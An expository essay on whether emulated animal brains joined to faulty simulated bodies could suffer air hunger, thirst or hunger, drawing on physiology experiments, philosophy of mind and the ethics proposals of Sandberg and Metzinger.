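Now suppose that the developer chooses a sodium level of 145, which many laboratories still count as normal. Osmolality becomes 299, and the predicted thirst is

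0.54 × (299 − 285) = 7.6 cm

on a 10 cm line. A 5% error in one constant has made the average person very thirsty.

If the body model includes a gut and a supply of water, drinking can correct this fault. A person with 40 litres of water in the body would have to drink about 2 litres to bring osmolality back to 285. If the salt level is a fixed number, drinking won't change it, and any early relief would probably wear off, as it did in the sham-drinking experiments.

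### Actions that have no effect

A paralysed person on a ventilator cannot take in more air, however strongly their brain signals them to breathe. This is the closest living parallel to an emulated brain whose outputs have no effect. The volunteers in the two full-paralysis experiments felt severe air hunger once their carbon dioxide rose.

Partial failure can also be very unpleasant. Noble recalls that as the curare took hold, his largest possible breath shrank to nearly the size of an ordinary one. He was in considerable distress until someone turned on the ventilator. He was more comfortable once fully paralysed, but later experiments did not reproduce that benefit, so his experience is weak evidence that a half-working connection is worse than none. It does suggest that a body model could carry out some of the brain's commands and still leave it short of air.

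This fault may be most likely to arise when an emulated brain is joined to physiology software that already has a breathing controller. *A Model of the Cardiorespiratory Response to Aerobic Exercise* describes such a controller. At a given oxygen level, its formula increases breathing in proportion to how far carbon dioxide is above a threshold. The researchers fitted the formula's constants to published measurements on people.

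If an engineer left a formula like this running, it would control how much the simulated body breathed, regardless of signals from the emulated brainstem. At rest this might do no harm, since the formula would hold carbon dioxide near 40. But if its threshold were 46 instead of 38, carbon dioxide would settle at about 48, a level that someone who cannot breathe more would rate about halfway up the air hunger scale. The emulated brain would signal for more air, but the signal would not change the breathing. Even a threshold that was right for the average person could be wrong for a particular brain.

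The command can be useful without going through the breathing muscles. The volunteers in *Self-control of level of mechanical ventilation to minimize CO2 induced air hunger* adjusted a ventilator themselves, and needed only some action that moved their lungs.

### A wrong set point

A simulated body could supply a reading that is normal for most people but wrong for the brain that receives it. The clearest example is the four ventilator patients who had adapted to 27 Torr of carbon dioxide. In the large 1996 experiment, air hunger began about 4 Torr above the resting level. If the same gap holds for a brain used to 27 Torr, air hunger would begin at about 31 Torr and, at the average rate of increase, reach the limit of tolerance at about 40 Torr, the textbook value for a healthy person. This is only an illustration, since four patients are too few to show whether the gap is the same.

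Patel, Chong and Baydur (2022), in *Methods and Applications in Respiratory Physiology*, describe a milder version of the problem in a patient with muscular dystrophy whose ventilator had gradually lowered their carbon dioxide to between 20 and 30 mmHg. Reducing each breath by just 30 to 50 ml made such a patient uncomfortable enough to demand the old settings back. This is a clinical observation, not an experimental result, but it agrees with the measurements on the four ventilator patients.

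The opposite error seems less dangerous for air hunger. A brain copied from someone with lung disease might be used to a carbon dioxide level of 55 mmHg. In a body set to 40, it would feel little urge to breathe. If the brain could control its breathing, carbon dioxide would rise until the urge returned.

Adaptation could make a wrong set point harmless within days, but only if the emulation includes what adapts. Some of the change takes place in the body. Welch and Mitchell give the equation that links carbon dioxide to the acidity of the blood. If B is the bicarbonate level in mmol/L, then

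pH = 6.1 + log(B/(0.03 × P)).

With B at 24 and P at 40, the pH is 7.40. Raising P to 50 lowers it to 7.30, which is more acidic. Over several days the kidneys retain bicarbonate, and the pH would return to 7.40 if B reached 30. A body model without kidneys would leave B at 24, and the chemoreceptors would keep detecting the more acidic pH.

The brain may also adapt. *Glutamate receptor plasticity in brainstem respiratory nuclei following chronic hypercapnia in goats* cites at least seven studies of healthy mammals in which breathing increased when carbon dioxide rose, then partly subsided while carbon dioxide stayed high. One study found no decline, and in another breathing fell and then rose again. The goat study examines receptors that brainstem neurons use to excite each other. Many current brain models fix the strength of every connection, so a set point that was distressing at first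 would be just as distressing a month later.

The five-day experiment at raised carbon dioxide suggests that even a brain that can change may not adapt. Once a brain has adapted to a faulty body, fixing the fault could also cause distress. If a program had held carbon dioxide at 27 for weeks, a software update that moved it straight to 40 would cause the same air hunger in the emulation that a sudden rise caused in the ventilator patients.

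### A brain and body at different speeds

A computer might run an emulated brain much faster than a living one. If the brain runs 100 times faster than its body, a four-second breath lasts 400 seconds for the brain, four times as long as Noble's ordinary breath hold of 100 seconds.

Unlike in a seven-minute breath hold, the body's carbon dioxide would hardly change, because only four seconds pass in the body. The brain would have a normal urge to breathe but would go for minutes without the usual rhythmic signals of the lungs stretching. Nobody knows whether that would be unpleasant. The greater danger is that any real disturbance would last 100 times longer for the brain. If climbing a virtual staircase raised the body's carbon dioxide for two minutes, the rise would last more than three hours for the brain.

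External controls can also be slow. *Automatic Control of Arterial Carbon Dioxide Tension in Mechanically Ventilated Patients* describes a ventilator controller that makes a correction every five minutes. In its example, a patient gets 2.8 litres of useful air a minute and has a carbon dioxide level of about 60 mmHg. A five-minute wait for the next correction is already bad for a patient who is awake, and it would last more than eight hours for a brain running 100 times faster.

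A body that runs too fast could be worse than one that runs too slowly. If the body ran 100 times faster than the brain, an ordinary two-second pause between breaths would give it 200 seconds to use up oxygen and produce carbon dioxide, so the emulation would suffocate between breaths. It would also lose a whole day's water in just over 14 minutes of the brain's time, and so become thirsty faster than it could drink.

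Wolven's essay shows how easily the timing of even a simple simulation can go wrong. A virtual thermostat starts at 69 degrees, the temperature changes by eight degrees an hour, and the clock counts an hour for every real millisecond. The thermostat's rules are all sensible, but the clock makes the heating switch on and off too fast for anyone to see.

Breathing is sensitive to timing because the brain responds to the level of carbon dioxide, which takes time to change. Schmickl and colleagues explain that when this response is strong, or when each change in breathing has a large effect on the gas, a small disturbance can grow into repeated swings in breathing. In computer tests of a breathing pacemaker, *Autonomous control of ventilation through closed-loop adaptive respiratory pacing* compared sensors with time constants of 2, 8 and 30 seconds, and the 8-second sensor gave more stable control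 than either the faster or the slower one.

A shared clock prevents most mismatches between the speed of the brain and the speed of the body. Eon's program advances its fly's brain and body together in 15-millisecond steps, so a faster computer speeds up both. A mismatch is more likely if someone connects a fast brain to a physical robot, or to physiology software that runs on its own clock.

### Does the risk peak at intermediate fidelity?

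The same missing signal can have opposite effects in a crude brain model and a detailed one. Suppose that a neuron's firing rate is

r = b + E − I,

or zero if that sum is negative. Here b is the rate at which the neuron fires by itself, E is the excitation it receives and I is the inhibition. Take a hunger neuron with b at 10, E at 0 and I at 9 in a well-fed animal. It fires once a second. If the body model leaves out leptin and the other signals that inhibit it, it fires ten times a second, and the animal's brain is in the state of a starving one.

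In a model where neurons never fire by themselves, b is zero, so the neuron stays silent even when the inhibition is missing. Shiu and colleagues' fly brain works like this, so leaving out its body chemistry should not set off an alarm. Adding spontaneous firing to such a model would make it more realistic but also more prone to false alarms.

At the other extreme, a detailed brain in a detailed body could correct most faults by breathing or drinking more. This suggests the danger might be greatest somewhere in the middle, when the brain has working alarms but the body is still crude.

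The argument is plausible, but fidelity is not one quantity. Let b now be the chance that the brain's alarm circuits work as in life, and s the chance that the body sends them the right signals and carries out their commands. If the two are independent, the chance of a false alarm is roughly

b × (1 − s).

If the brain and body models improve together, so that b and s are always equal, the risk is highest when both are one half. But if only the brain model improves, the risk keeps rising. It is therefore more accurate to attribute the risk to the gap between a good brain model and a poor body model.

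An emulation could easily have realistic hunger and thirst neurons before it has realistic blood. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting detailed data on the structure, activity and molecules of small animals' nervous systems to find out which details an emulation needs. They also report that researchers do not yet routinely connect their models to a body and an environment.

High fidelity might not be safe. A perfectly simulated starving body would make a perfectly simulated brain hungry, even if the program had no faults. A small fault that a crude emulation would not register could also distress a good one, whose distress might be more like a living animal's. The formula counts only false alarms, so it leaves out these risks.

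Crude brain models may not be safe either, since an error could leave an alarm circuit permanently active. An error could also turn the alarm off. *Failure to breathe persists without air hunger or alarm following amygdala seizures* describes patients who stopped breathing during and after electrical stimulation of the amygdala. Their carbon dioxide rose, but they felt no air hunger and did not know they had stopped breathing. The researchers suspect that the stimulation disrupted the insula. An error in the emulated brain could therefore block a feeling that the body model would otherwise cause, and nobody could tell this from the carbon dioxide level alone.

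### Why no one might notice

Volunteers in air hunger experiments can get relief in two ways. In one study that *Air Hunger* describes, when a person pressed the button for "intolerable", the experimenters reduced the carbon dioxide at once, and relief came within two to five breaths. Anyone who couldn't wait could take out the mouthpiece. An emulation can do neither unless someone builds in the means. It may also have no voice and no chest muscles with which to gasp, so it could be in distress without showing it, like the men who received succinylcholine, who lay completely still while they were terrified.

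Hospital staff often miss breathlessness even in patients who can communicate, and the textbook chapter *Dyspnea* says that staff routinely ask about pain but rarely about air hunger. A research team watching a simulated animal would have less reason than hospital staff to check for air hunger.

Animals are a closer comparison than patients because they cannot describe what they feel. According to *Air Hunger*, researchers have no accepted way to measure air hunger in animals. The review presents one promising test, in which rats had five minutes in a chamber with food and avoided the chamber once carbon dioxide rose above 10%. This test only works if the rat can move. An emulated rat in the same air, with no working connection to its legs, would stay beside the food whether or not it felt air hunger.

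The way engineers connect brains to bodies could hide distress. Eon reads only a few of its fly's output neurons, so any activity in the rest has no effect on the body. A program trained on an emulated mouse the way the digital sphinx's was trained might learn to turn a suffocating mouse's brain activity into a normal walk.

The body's readings can be misleading too. A log that shows carbon dioxide at 40 looks fine, but the brain may be used to 27, or a faulty sensor may be sending it a reading of 50. If the brain also runs 100 times faster than real time, it goes through more than four days between an operator's hourly checks.

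Ordinary testing might make matters worse. Zanichelli and colleagues propose comparing an emulation's activity and behaviour with those of the living animal, and treating any difference as a sign that the model needs correction. Suppose an emulated mouse is restless because its simulated blood is too salty. The team might conclude that some connections between neurons are too strong and weaken them until the mouse behaves normally, even though its thirst neurons could still be firing.

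## Would an emulated brain feel a simulated deficit?

Suppose an emulated mouse's thirst neurons fire because someone made its simulated blood too salty. The mouse is in distress only if the emulation can feel anything, and only if a false reading can produce a feeling when no real body is short of water. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a computer could feel. Experiments on air hunger, thirst and hunger cannot settle that question, but they are good evidence on whether a false reading can produce a feeling.

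### Searle's beer cans

In 1982 the philosopher John Searle used thirst as an example in "The Myth of the Computer", his review in The New York Review of Books of a book edited by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett. He was attacking the view that anything running the right program has a mind. A computer could simulate every step by which angiotensin II leads to thirst. A computer need not be made of silicon chips, so Searle imagined running the simulation on a vast contraption of beer cans. At the end, a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. He thought it absurd to believe the contraption was thirsty.

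The argument behind the example is roughly that brains cause thirst through their particular physics and chemistry, while a program is only a set of rules for changing symbols, which almost any material can be arranged to follow. On this view, beer cans do not gain the brain's powers by following the rules, so following the rules is not enough to cause thirst.

Searle (2002) grants that a computer could simulate a brain in the sense in which it can simulate the weather, but a simulated storm gets nobody wet. A comment in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives the opposite example of a simulated calculator, which really does add. Whether an emulated brain would feel thirst therefore depends largely on whether thirst is more like rain or more like addition.

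Dennett replied in a letter that June that a program has real effects once it runs on a machine with sensors and motors, as when a computer controls an oil refinery. Searle had conceded that a computer could in principle control a human body exactly as a brain does, so Dennett asked what the computer's missing power was supposed to do. If the power is physical, other people should be able to detect its effects, yet it would change nothing the body did or said. Dennett did not believe such a power existed. He also thought Searle was looking for thirst at the wrong level. No single part of a person enjoys a pizza, so nobody should expect any single beer can to be thirsty.

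Searle answered that two machines can do the same work on different principles, as a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed. He denied that his view was mysterious. He held that neurons cause thirst, and that thirst is a higher-level feature of the brain, much as liquidity is a feature of water. He thought something other than a brain could be thirsty, but only if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's.

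The locomotive example is a good objection to judging minds by behaviour alone, but a weaker one to brain emulation, which is meant to copy how the brain works as well as what it does. Dennett's refinery example does not quite fit either, because an emulated brain in a simulated body controls nothing outside the computer.

### Copying a circuit and printing a sentence

A programmer could produce the words "I am thirsty" with one line of code. That line would have no connection to salt or water, and deleting it would change nothing else in the program. In an accurate copy of the thirst circuit connected to a working simulated body, a higher salt reading makes the thirst neurons fire, the animal looks for water, and drinking quietens the neurons. Interfering with any of these steps changes the ones that follow.

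The cause of a system's output matters when people judge what the output means. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* that a language model's reports of its feelings may only reflect its training. An emulated mouse that searched for water without being trained to would do so because of a copy of the mechanism that makes living mice thirsty.

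But Searle's beer cans already simulate the neurons as well as the sentence, so his opponents need a further argument that copying the activity is enough. Most of them are functionalists, who hold that a mental state depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what the parts are made of.

David Chalmers and others argue that a silicon brain would feel what the original felt. In their best-known argument, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond in exactly the same way. If the person is thirsty and the surgeon starts with the salt sensors, each new part sends the same signals as the old cell, so the person keeps asking for water. It is hard to believe that the thirst vanishes with the thousandth cell, or that it fades while the person keeps describing it in the same words.

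The neuroscientist Anil Seth collects the main objections in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Ned Block thinks the argument assumes its conclusion. If feeling depends on living cells, the thirst would fade, and the person might not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Rosa Cao doubts that silicon parts could respond as neurons do. Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, and the replacements would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect neurons from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so a neuron's signalling partly serves to keep it alive.

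These are serious objections to replacing neurons in a living head. They are weaker objections to emulation, since a program can include nitric oxide and metabolism if someone can measure them and has enough computing power. Seth replies that such a simulation might be inexact and would still be a different computation from the brain's. His objections are stronger against current brain models such as Eon's fly, whose neurons have no metabolism.

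### Does feeling need something at stake?

Some thinkers would say that even a perfect copy of the circuit lacks what matters most, a life that could go well or badly. In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson starts from the fact that a living cell constantly rebuilds itself and dies if it stops. Sugar is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. Nothing is good or bad in this way for a computer that runs equally well whatever numbers it holds.

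Antonio Damasio describes feelings as mental expressions of the state of life in the body. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that signals from inside the body differ in kind from signals about the outside world because they bear directly on whether the organism survives. Seth defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon.

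If they are right, nothing is wrong with an emulated brain whose carbon dioxide reading is 50 mmHg. A bad reading does not harm the computer, whereas living neurons begin to die within minutes without oxygen.

It is hard to say what about life matters for consciousness. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Godfrey-Smith (2025) shares Seth's general view, but in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* he argues that Seth relies too much on the theory that brains work by prediction. Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of the view in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* and finds neither entirely compelling. In one version, a computer without something like a metabolism could never become sophisticated enough to be conscious. That version would be much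 weaker if an emulated mouse behaved just like a living one.

If having something at stake is what matters, engineers might be able to build that into a machine. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose robots that must keep their own bodies within safe limits. Recent work on soft materials makes this more practical, since some artificial skins can detect and locate damage and some materials can repair themselves. Man and Damasio expect such machines to behave more flexibly and to have "equivalents to feeling", which is more cautious than claiming that the machines would feel.

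In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven later tried a small version of the idea in software. They trained a neural network to recognise images such as handwritten digits, and let the images it identified raise or lower its ability to learn, so a mistake could damage the network itself. This arrangement helped when the correct labels kept changing. Hardly anyone would say that this network suffers, so a program can have something to lose, in a limited sense, without giving much reason to think it feels.

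A programmer could do the same to an emulation by making its simulated neurons fail when the simulated oxygen runs out. A detailed model might include this anyway. It would be strange if that one addition turned an unfeeling simulation into a suffering one. People who think feeling needs something at stake can accept that it would, or insist that the danger must be to a physical body. Seth seems to lean towards requiring a physical body. According to Solms and colleagues, he accepts that robots with real needs for energy and repair might count as artificially alive.

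### An agent with three needs

Mark Solms, who ties feeling to homeostasis and places its source in the brainstem, thinks a purely virtual body could be enough for feeling. He and his colleagues are building a software agent that must meet three different needs in a simple virtual world to "survive". Another part of the software tracks the true state of the simulated body and world, which the agent can never access. At each step, the agent receives a limited set of signals, uses them to estimate how its body is doing, and sends back an action. It prioritizes one need at a time and changes its plans according to how confident it is that they will work.

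Solms and colleagues argue that a feeling has three features, and that a system like this could have all of them. A feeling is good or bad for the one who has it. It also differs in kind from other feelings. If an animal in a burning building added 8 out of 10 for overheating to 8 out of 10 for suffocation and acted only on the total, it might escape the flames and die from lack of air. Finally, only the most pressing needs are felt. Breathing usually goes unnoticed, and the need for air is felt when the automatic response stops working.

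In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness chose the test they found most convincing for consciousness in non-human agents. In that test, an animal keeps returning to a place where it once received a pleasant drug with no food value. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass a similar test by returning to a place where the signals had once led to a need being met, even after they no longer did. But they concede that a program with a faulty sensor could do this without feeling anything, so they base their case on the mechanism rather than the behaviour.

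The argument therefore depends mostly on a definition. Searle could agree with every detail of how the program works and still deny that it feels anything. In *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of machines that monitor their own internal state, Candia-Rivera (2026) recommends similar designs but holds that such machines act without "genuine concern". The emphasis on uncertainty also fits awkwardly with the air hunger experiments, because the volunteers knew why they were short of air and how to make it stop, and they still found it intolerable. Solms could reply that the relevant uncertainty is in the brain's control of breathing, whatever the person believes.

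Solms and colleagues also treat the body as external to the system that regulates it, a view that does not depend on their theory of feeling. A brain can track the amount of water in the body only through signals, which can be wrong.

### Feelings that follow the signal

The best evidence that a false signal of suffocation is enough to cause air hunger comes from volunteers who had ample oxygen. They found a rise in carbon dioxide of about 6 mmHg intolerable. Such a rise usually signals suffocation, but theirs was not dangerous, and other people have spent five days with a larger one.

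Thirst and hunger can come apart from need in the same way, and a need can also exist without the feeling.

| Case | Is the body in need? | Alarm signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with extra oxygen, raised carbon dioxide and restricted breathing | No shortage of oxygen | Strong | Intolerable air hunger |
| People born without working leptin | No, their fat stores are large | Strong | Intense hunger |
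| Mice with enough water whose thirst neurons are stimulated with light | No | Strong | They work to stop it |
| Children with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome holding their breath | Yes, increasingly | Apparently absent | No discomfort |
| Thirsty animals that drink but absorb no water | Yes | Weakened for a time | They stop drinking for a time |

Let p be the chance that a particular emulation can feel anything. Let q be the chance that, if it can, a false reading that activates its alarm circuits would distress it. The chance that such a reading causes distress is then

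p × q.

The laboratory evidence is a reason to think that if an emulated mouse can feel, a simulated water shortage would almost certainly distress it. The evidence has no bearing on whether the mouse can feel. Someone who thinks there is only a 2% chance that it can should put the chance of distress at slightly under 2%.

One weakness in this argument is that the volunteers' signals were not strictly false, because their carbon dioxide was high even though they were in no danger. The mice are a clearer example of a false signal because the light made their thirst neurons fire without any change in their blood. But mice cannot describe what they feel, so the human and animal evidence is stronger together.

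A more important objection is that all these people and animals were alive. The experiments removed one need, but the volunteers' hearts were still beating and their bodies were still regulating temperature, blood sugar and much else. Perhaps a false bodily signal can cause a feeling only in a living body.

Other experiments show that people can still feel air hunger when they are completely paralysed, or after spinal injuries that presumably remove all feeling from the chest. No experiment has tested whether air hunger requires a supply of blood to living neurons, because a person loses consciousness within seconds without it. The objection therefore still stands, but mainly as a claim about living brain cells. It is a reason to doubt that an emulation can feel anything, but not a reason to think that an emulation capable of enjoying a virtual meal would feel no distress during virtual suffocation.

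One could also object that a false alarm may produce a feeling only because the alarm has usually been true, and a number typed into a program has no such history. People born without working leptin weaken this objection, because they are intensely hungry despite never having had a normal leptin signal. Their hunger circuits do have an evolutionary history, but an emulation would copy circuits with the same history.

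### A program with a variable called hunger

If false readings can cause distress in an emulation, one might worry about any program that keeps a number for hunger. Many do. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews a family of learning programs that try to keep internal quantities near a target. Much of this work builds on Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, who defined an agent's drive as its distance from its set points. If hᵢ is the current level of one internal quantity and hᵢ* is its set point, the drive is

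D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where the sum runs over all the quantities, and n and m control how quickly the drive grows. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

For example, if an agent regulates only energy, and n is 2 and m is 1, its drive is the square of its energy shortfall. If the agent is 20 units short and eats 5 units of food, its reward is 400 − 225 = 175. If it is only 10 units short, the same food gives a reward of 100 − 25 = 75. Food gives the agent more reward when its shortfall is larger, just as food is worth more to a mouse when it is hungry. Candia-Rivera describes a variant with a preferred range instead of a single target. In that variant, the program subtracts a penalty for leaving the range from its reward for doing a task.

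Like an emulated hunger circuit, such a program contains a quantity that rises when energy is short, makes eating more likely and affects what the system learns. Someone could also set either one wrongly, so that a well-fed agent behaved as if it were starving.

However, the sign of a reward is no evidence of whether an agent is in distress. Suppose a programmer adds 1,000 to every reward. If the agent runs forever and discounts each later step by a factor γ, the total for every possible plan rises by the same amount, 1,000/(1 − γ). The agent ranks its plans as before and behaves identically, but rewards that were negative may now all be positive. If a negative reward were painful in itself, this change would remove the pain without changing the agent's behavior.

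The name "hunger" is no better as evidence, because the programmer could change it to "battery" and the program would run the same way. Searle made this point more generally in a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, arguing that a physical object is a symbol only if someone uses it, or could use it, as one. Renaming the parts of an emulated circuit would also change nothing, but thousands of those parts would still affect one another as their counterparts do in a hungry mouse's brain.

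That match is the main reason to worry about an emulation, and the hunger variable lacks it. In a living mouse, AgRP neurons fall quiet at the sight of food, leave a drive that lasts half an hour, and suppress signals of fullness and sickness. The hunger variable is a single number and does none of these things. Someone who thinks feeling is nothing more than reducing a drive would have to worry about both systems, as well as many simple programs and perhaps thermostats. Solms's view is stricter because it requires several competing needs and uncertainty about how to meet them.

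### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Nobody can yet say whether an emulation feels, so Sandberg proposed that people assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. BioEdge explains that researchers would then owe a software brain the same respect as a laboratory animal. Many countries require ethical approval before researchers deprive a mouse of water for two days. Under Sandberg's proposal, researchers would need similar approval to give an emulated mouse the salt reading of a mouse in that state.

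Sandberg applies the same reasoning to people. He told Live Science that it is better to assume emulated people have feelings and rights, even if we doubt it. The rule's main advantage is that it does not require a theory of consciousness. It also implicitly covers thirst and air hunger, because a real mouse can feel both.

One objection is that the rule is too cautious. If emulations feel nothing, the rule slows down research for no benefit, and some of that research could replace experiments on live animals. The strength of this objection depends on how likely emulations are to suffer and how many times they are run. Suppose an emulated mouse has a 5% chance of being able to suffer as much as a live one. Replacing one live mouse with one run of the emulation then reduces expected suffering by 95%. But if researchers run the emulation more than 20 times because copies are easy to make, expected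 suffering is greater than with the live mouse.

In other ways the rule may not be cautious enough. It applies existing standards for treating animals, which allow a good deal of suffering. It also gives little guidance for situations no living animal has been in, such as a week with normal carbon dioxide and motionless lungs. A faulty simulated body could put an emulation in a worse state than any the original animal experienced, so the original is a poor guide to how bad that state could be.

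It is also unclear how close a copy has to be before the rule applies. In 2003 the biophysicist Rodney Cotterill described CyberChild, a simulated infant with a virtual body that needed feeding. Its network modelled many brain regions, with only 21 neurons in each. CyberChild did not copy any particular child, and hardly anyone would give it the protections owed to a real one. Yet Sandberg has said it worried him, because it had more of the organisation of a whole animal than some much larger brain simulations do.

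### Metzinger's moratorium

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would stop much earlier. In *Artificial suffering* (2021), he calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or "knowingly risks" it. He argues that any being that can suffer matters morally, and that artificial minds could one day greatly outnumber living ones. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness or suffering, so nobody can tell in advance which systems would suffer. A mistake could create suffering on an enormous scale and might be hard to undo.

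Metzinger holds that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a sense of itself, has negative states that it experiences as its own, and cannot step back and see those states as mere representations. The air hunger volunteers illustrate the last condition, since they found the signal intolerable even though they knew it was harmless. Reliably removing any one of the four conditions would prevent suffering. That might be possible in a machine designed from scratch, but an accurate copy of a brain would tend to have all four. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) considers whether a machine could have the useful functions of pain without the suffering, and raises doubts that it could.

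Metzinger's concern also applies to faulty simulated bodies. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he warned that the first conscious machines would have all sorts of deficits and experience them, and that nobody would represent the machines on an ethics committee. In the Sentience Institute interview *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he said that anyone who wants to minimise suffering should always err on the side of caution.

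*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case for a moratorium rests on a category error. If the error is applying words such as "suffering" to machines, the objection assumes the point in dispute, that machines cannot suffer. Metzinger's case requires only a reasonable chance that they can.

The ban's scope is a more practical problem, because whether a project "knowingly risks" consciousness depends on which theory one accepts. Someone who follows Searle could emulate a whole mouse brain and sincerely deny taking any risk, while someone who follows Solms might have to stop working on an agent with three needs. The ban could also block experiments that would help show which systems suffer. And it gives no weight to good experiences artificial minds might have, although someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering will not mind that.

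For brain emulation, the case for a ban is weakest with today's simulated flies, which have very simple neurons and no blood chemistry. It is stronger for Eon's planned mouse brain, which would contain working copies of the circuits for air hunger, thirst and hunger if the project succeeded. Even then, a total ban is more than is needed to deal with a false salt reading, unless no one can check or correct the reading.

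## Would blocking pain prevent this distress, and what else could?

Silencing every nociceptor in an emulated mouse would stop a pinched tail from hurting, but it would not block the signals for air hunger, thirst and hunger. Those signals come from carbon dioxide sensors, salt sensors and AgRP neurons, which are not nociceptors, and they reach the rest of the brain without using the spinal pathways for pain.

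A developer may leave pain out by accident, because a simulated injury activates nociceptors only if someone has written the code for it. An emulation could therefore be free of pain from the start and still have a badly wrong carbon dioxide reading.

### People born without pain

Several genetic disorders remove or reduce pain from birth. They damage different parts of the nervous system, so evidence from one does not apply to the others.

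The most selective loss of pain comes from mutations in SCN9A, the gene for a sodium channel called Nav1.7 that helps nociceptors fire. In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and their colleagues found such mutations in children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. People with this condition also cannot smell, but they can feel touch, warmth and cold. Doctors do not usually report that they lose thirst, hunger or control of breathing. This is the best human evidence that thirst, hunger and air hunger do not depend on pain, but it is weak because no one appears to have given these people a carbon dioxide test and asked them to rate their air hunger.

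In 2016, Tiago Branco, Scott Sternson and their colleagues reported that Nav1.7 also helps neurons in the mouse hypothalamus, including AgRP neurons, add up their inputs over time. Deleting its gene from these neurons changed the animals' weight. A developer who switched Nav1.7 off throughout a detailed emulation to prevent pain would therefore also alter the emulation's hunger circuits.

Congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (an inability to sweat) results from mutations in another gene, NTRK1. Nociceptors and the nerve cells that control sweating both need the receptor it encodes in order to develop. Affected children overheat easily, and some die of fever very young. Yasuhiro Indo, who helped identify the gene's role, argues that they lack part of their interoception as well as pain. Even so, a lack of hunger or thirst is not a usual sign of the disorder.

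People with familial dysautonomia feel less pain than normal, and their breathing responds poorly to low oxygen. Doctors warn them about swimming underwater because they may not feel the need to come up for air. The ELP1 mutations that cause the disorder damage many sensory and autonomic nerves, including those that carry signals from the carotid bodies. This damage explains the missing urge to breathe better than the loss of pain does. Congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, which abolishes air hunger from carbon dioxide, is also a disorder of breathing control.

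### What pain and air hunger share

Pain and air hunger both activate the insula, and they interact. Dangers, Laviolette and colleagues studied this interaction in *Interactions Between Dyspnea and the Brain Processing of Nociceptive Stimuli* (2015), using a laser that stings the skin. Twelve healthy volunteers received a pulse on the back of the hand every ten seconds while scalp electrodes recorded the brain's response. They breathed freely for ten minutes, then on a ventilator set to match their own breathing, and then with carbon dioxide added to the ventilator's air, which raised their discomfort to 63% of the scale.

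The brain's response to the laser shrank by 24.0% on average when volunteers were on the ventilator alone, and by a further 22.6% with air hunger. Its response to harmless electrical pulses at the wrist did not change, so distraction alone probably doesn't explain the weaker response to the laser.

The volunteers did not rate their pain during these runs, so the experiment measured only a brain response that usually follows pain. They also all went through the conditions in the same order. Responses to a laser fade with repetition, and this one did not recover significantly after the carbon dioxide returned to normal, so repetition may explain part of the decline.

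The same research group had found earlier that air hunger does not weaken a spinal reflex to painful stimulation, although breathing against a resistance does. Air hunger therefore seems to interfere with pain in the brain rather than in the spinal cord. Dangers and colleagues suggest that air hunger and pain may compete for the insula, but they call their more detailed account of the brain regions involved highly speculative.

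Two feelings can compete without one depending on the other. Takashi Nishino and his colleagues reported in 1999 that experimental pain made experimental breathing discomfort worse, which is some evidence that pain can add to breathlessness. Blocking pain might therefore help a little in an emulation that was both hurt and short of air, but one that was only short of air would have no pain to block.

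### Morphine in the laboratory

Morphine and other opioids relieve air hunger as well as pain. Banzett, Adams and colleagues (2011), in *Using Laboratory Models to Test Treatment*, gave six healthy volunteers morphine on one day and a placebo on another, without telling them which was which. The intravenous dose was 0.07 mg per kilogram of body weight, or about 5 mg for a 70 kg person. The researchers had already found the carbon dioxide level at which each person rated their discomfort at 60% of the scale, typically 8.5 mmHg above the resting level. At the same carbon dioxide level after morphine, discomfort was 65% lower, or roughly 20% of the scale. The placebo had no effect.

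Morphine also weakened the drive to breathe. When the volunteers could breathe freely at that carbon dioxide level, they took in 28% less air than before. This looks too small to explain a 65% fall in discomfort, but it could be enough if air hunger is the part of the drive that lung movement has not cancelled. Suppose that the drive is 100 and lung movement cancels 57 of it, which leaves 43. If morphine reduces the drive to 72 and lung movement still cancels 57, only 15 is left, which is 65% less. (The match depends on choosing 57, so the example shows only that the explanation is possible.)

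If morphine relieved air hunger only by weakening breathing, the people whose breathing weakened most should have had the most relief. Banzett and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two. This suggests that morphine also acts on the feeling more directly, but the evidence is weak because the study had only six people.

The relief does not extend to every kind of unpleasant breathing. *Air Hunger* compares these results with a 1990 experiment in which people took codeine, another opioid, and breathed against heavy resistances. Codeine did not reduce their discomfort, although a cold-water test confirmed that it was relieving pain. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments used different drugs and the resistances were not very unpleasant to begin with.

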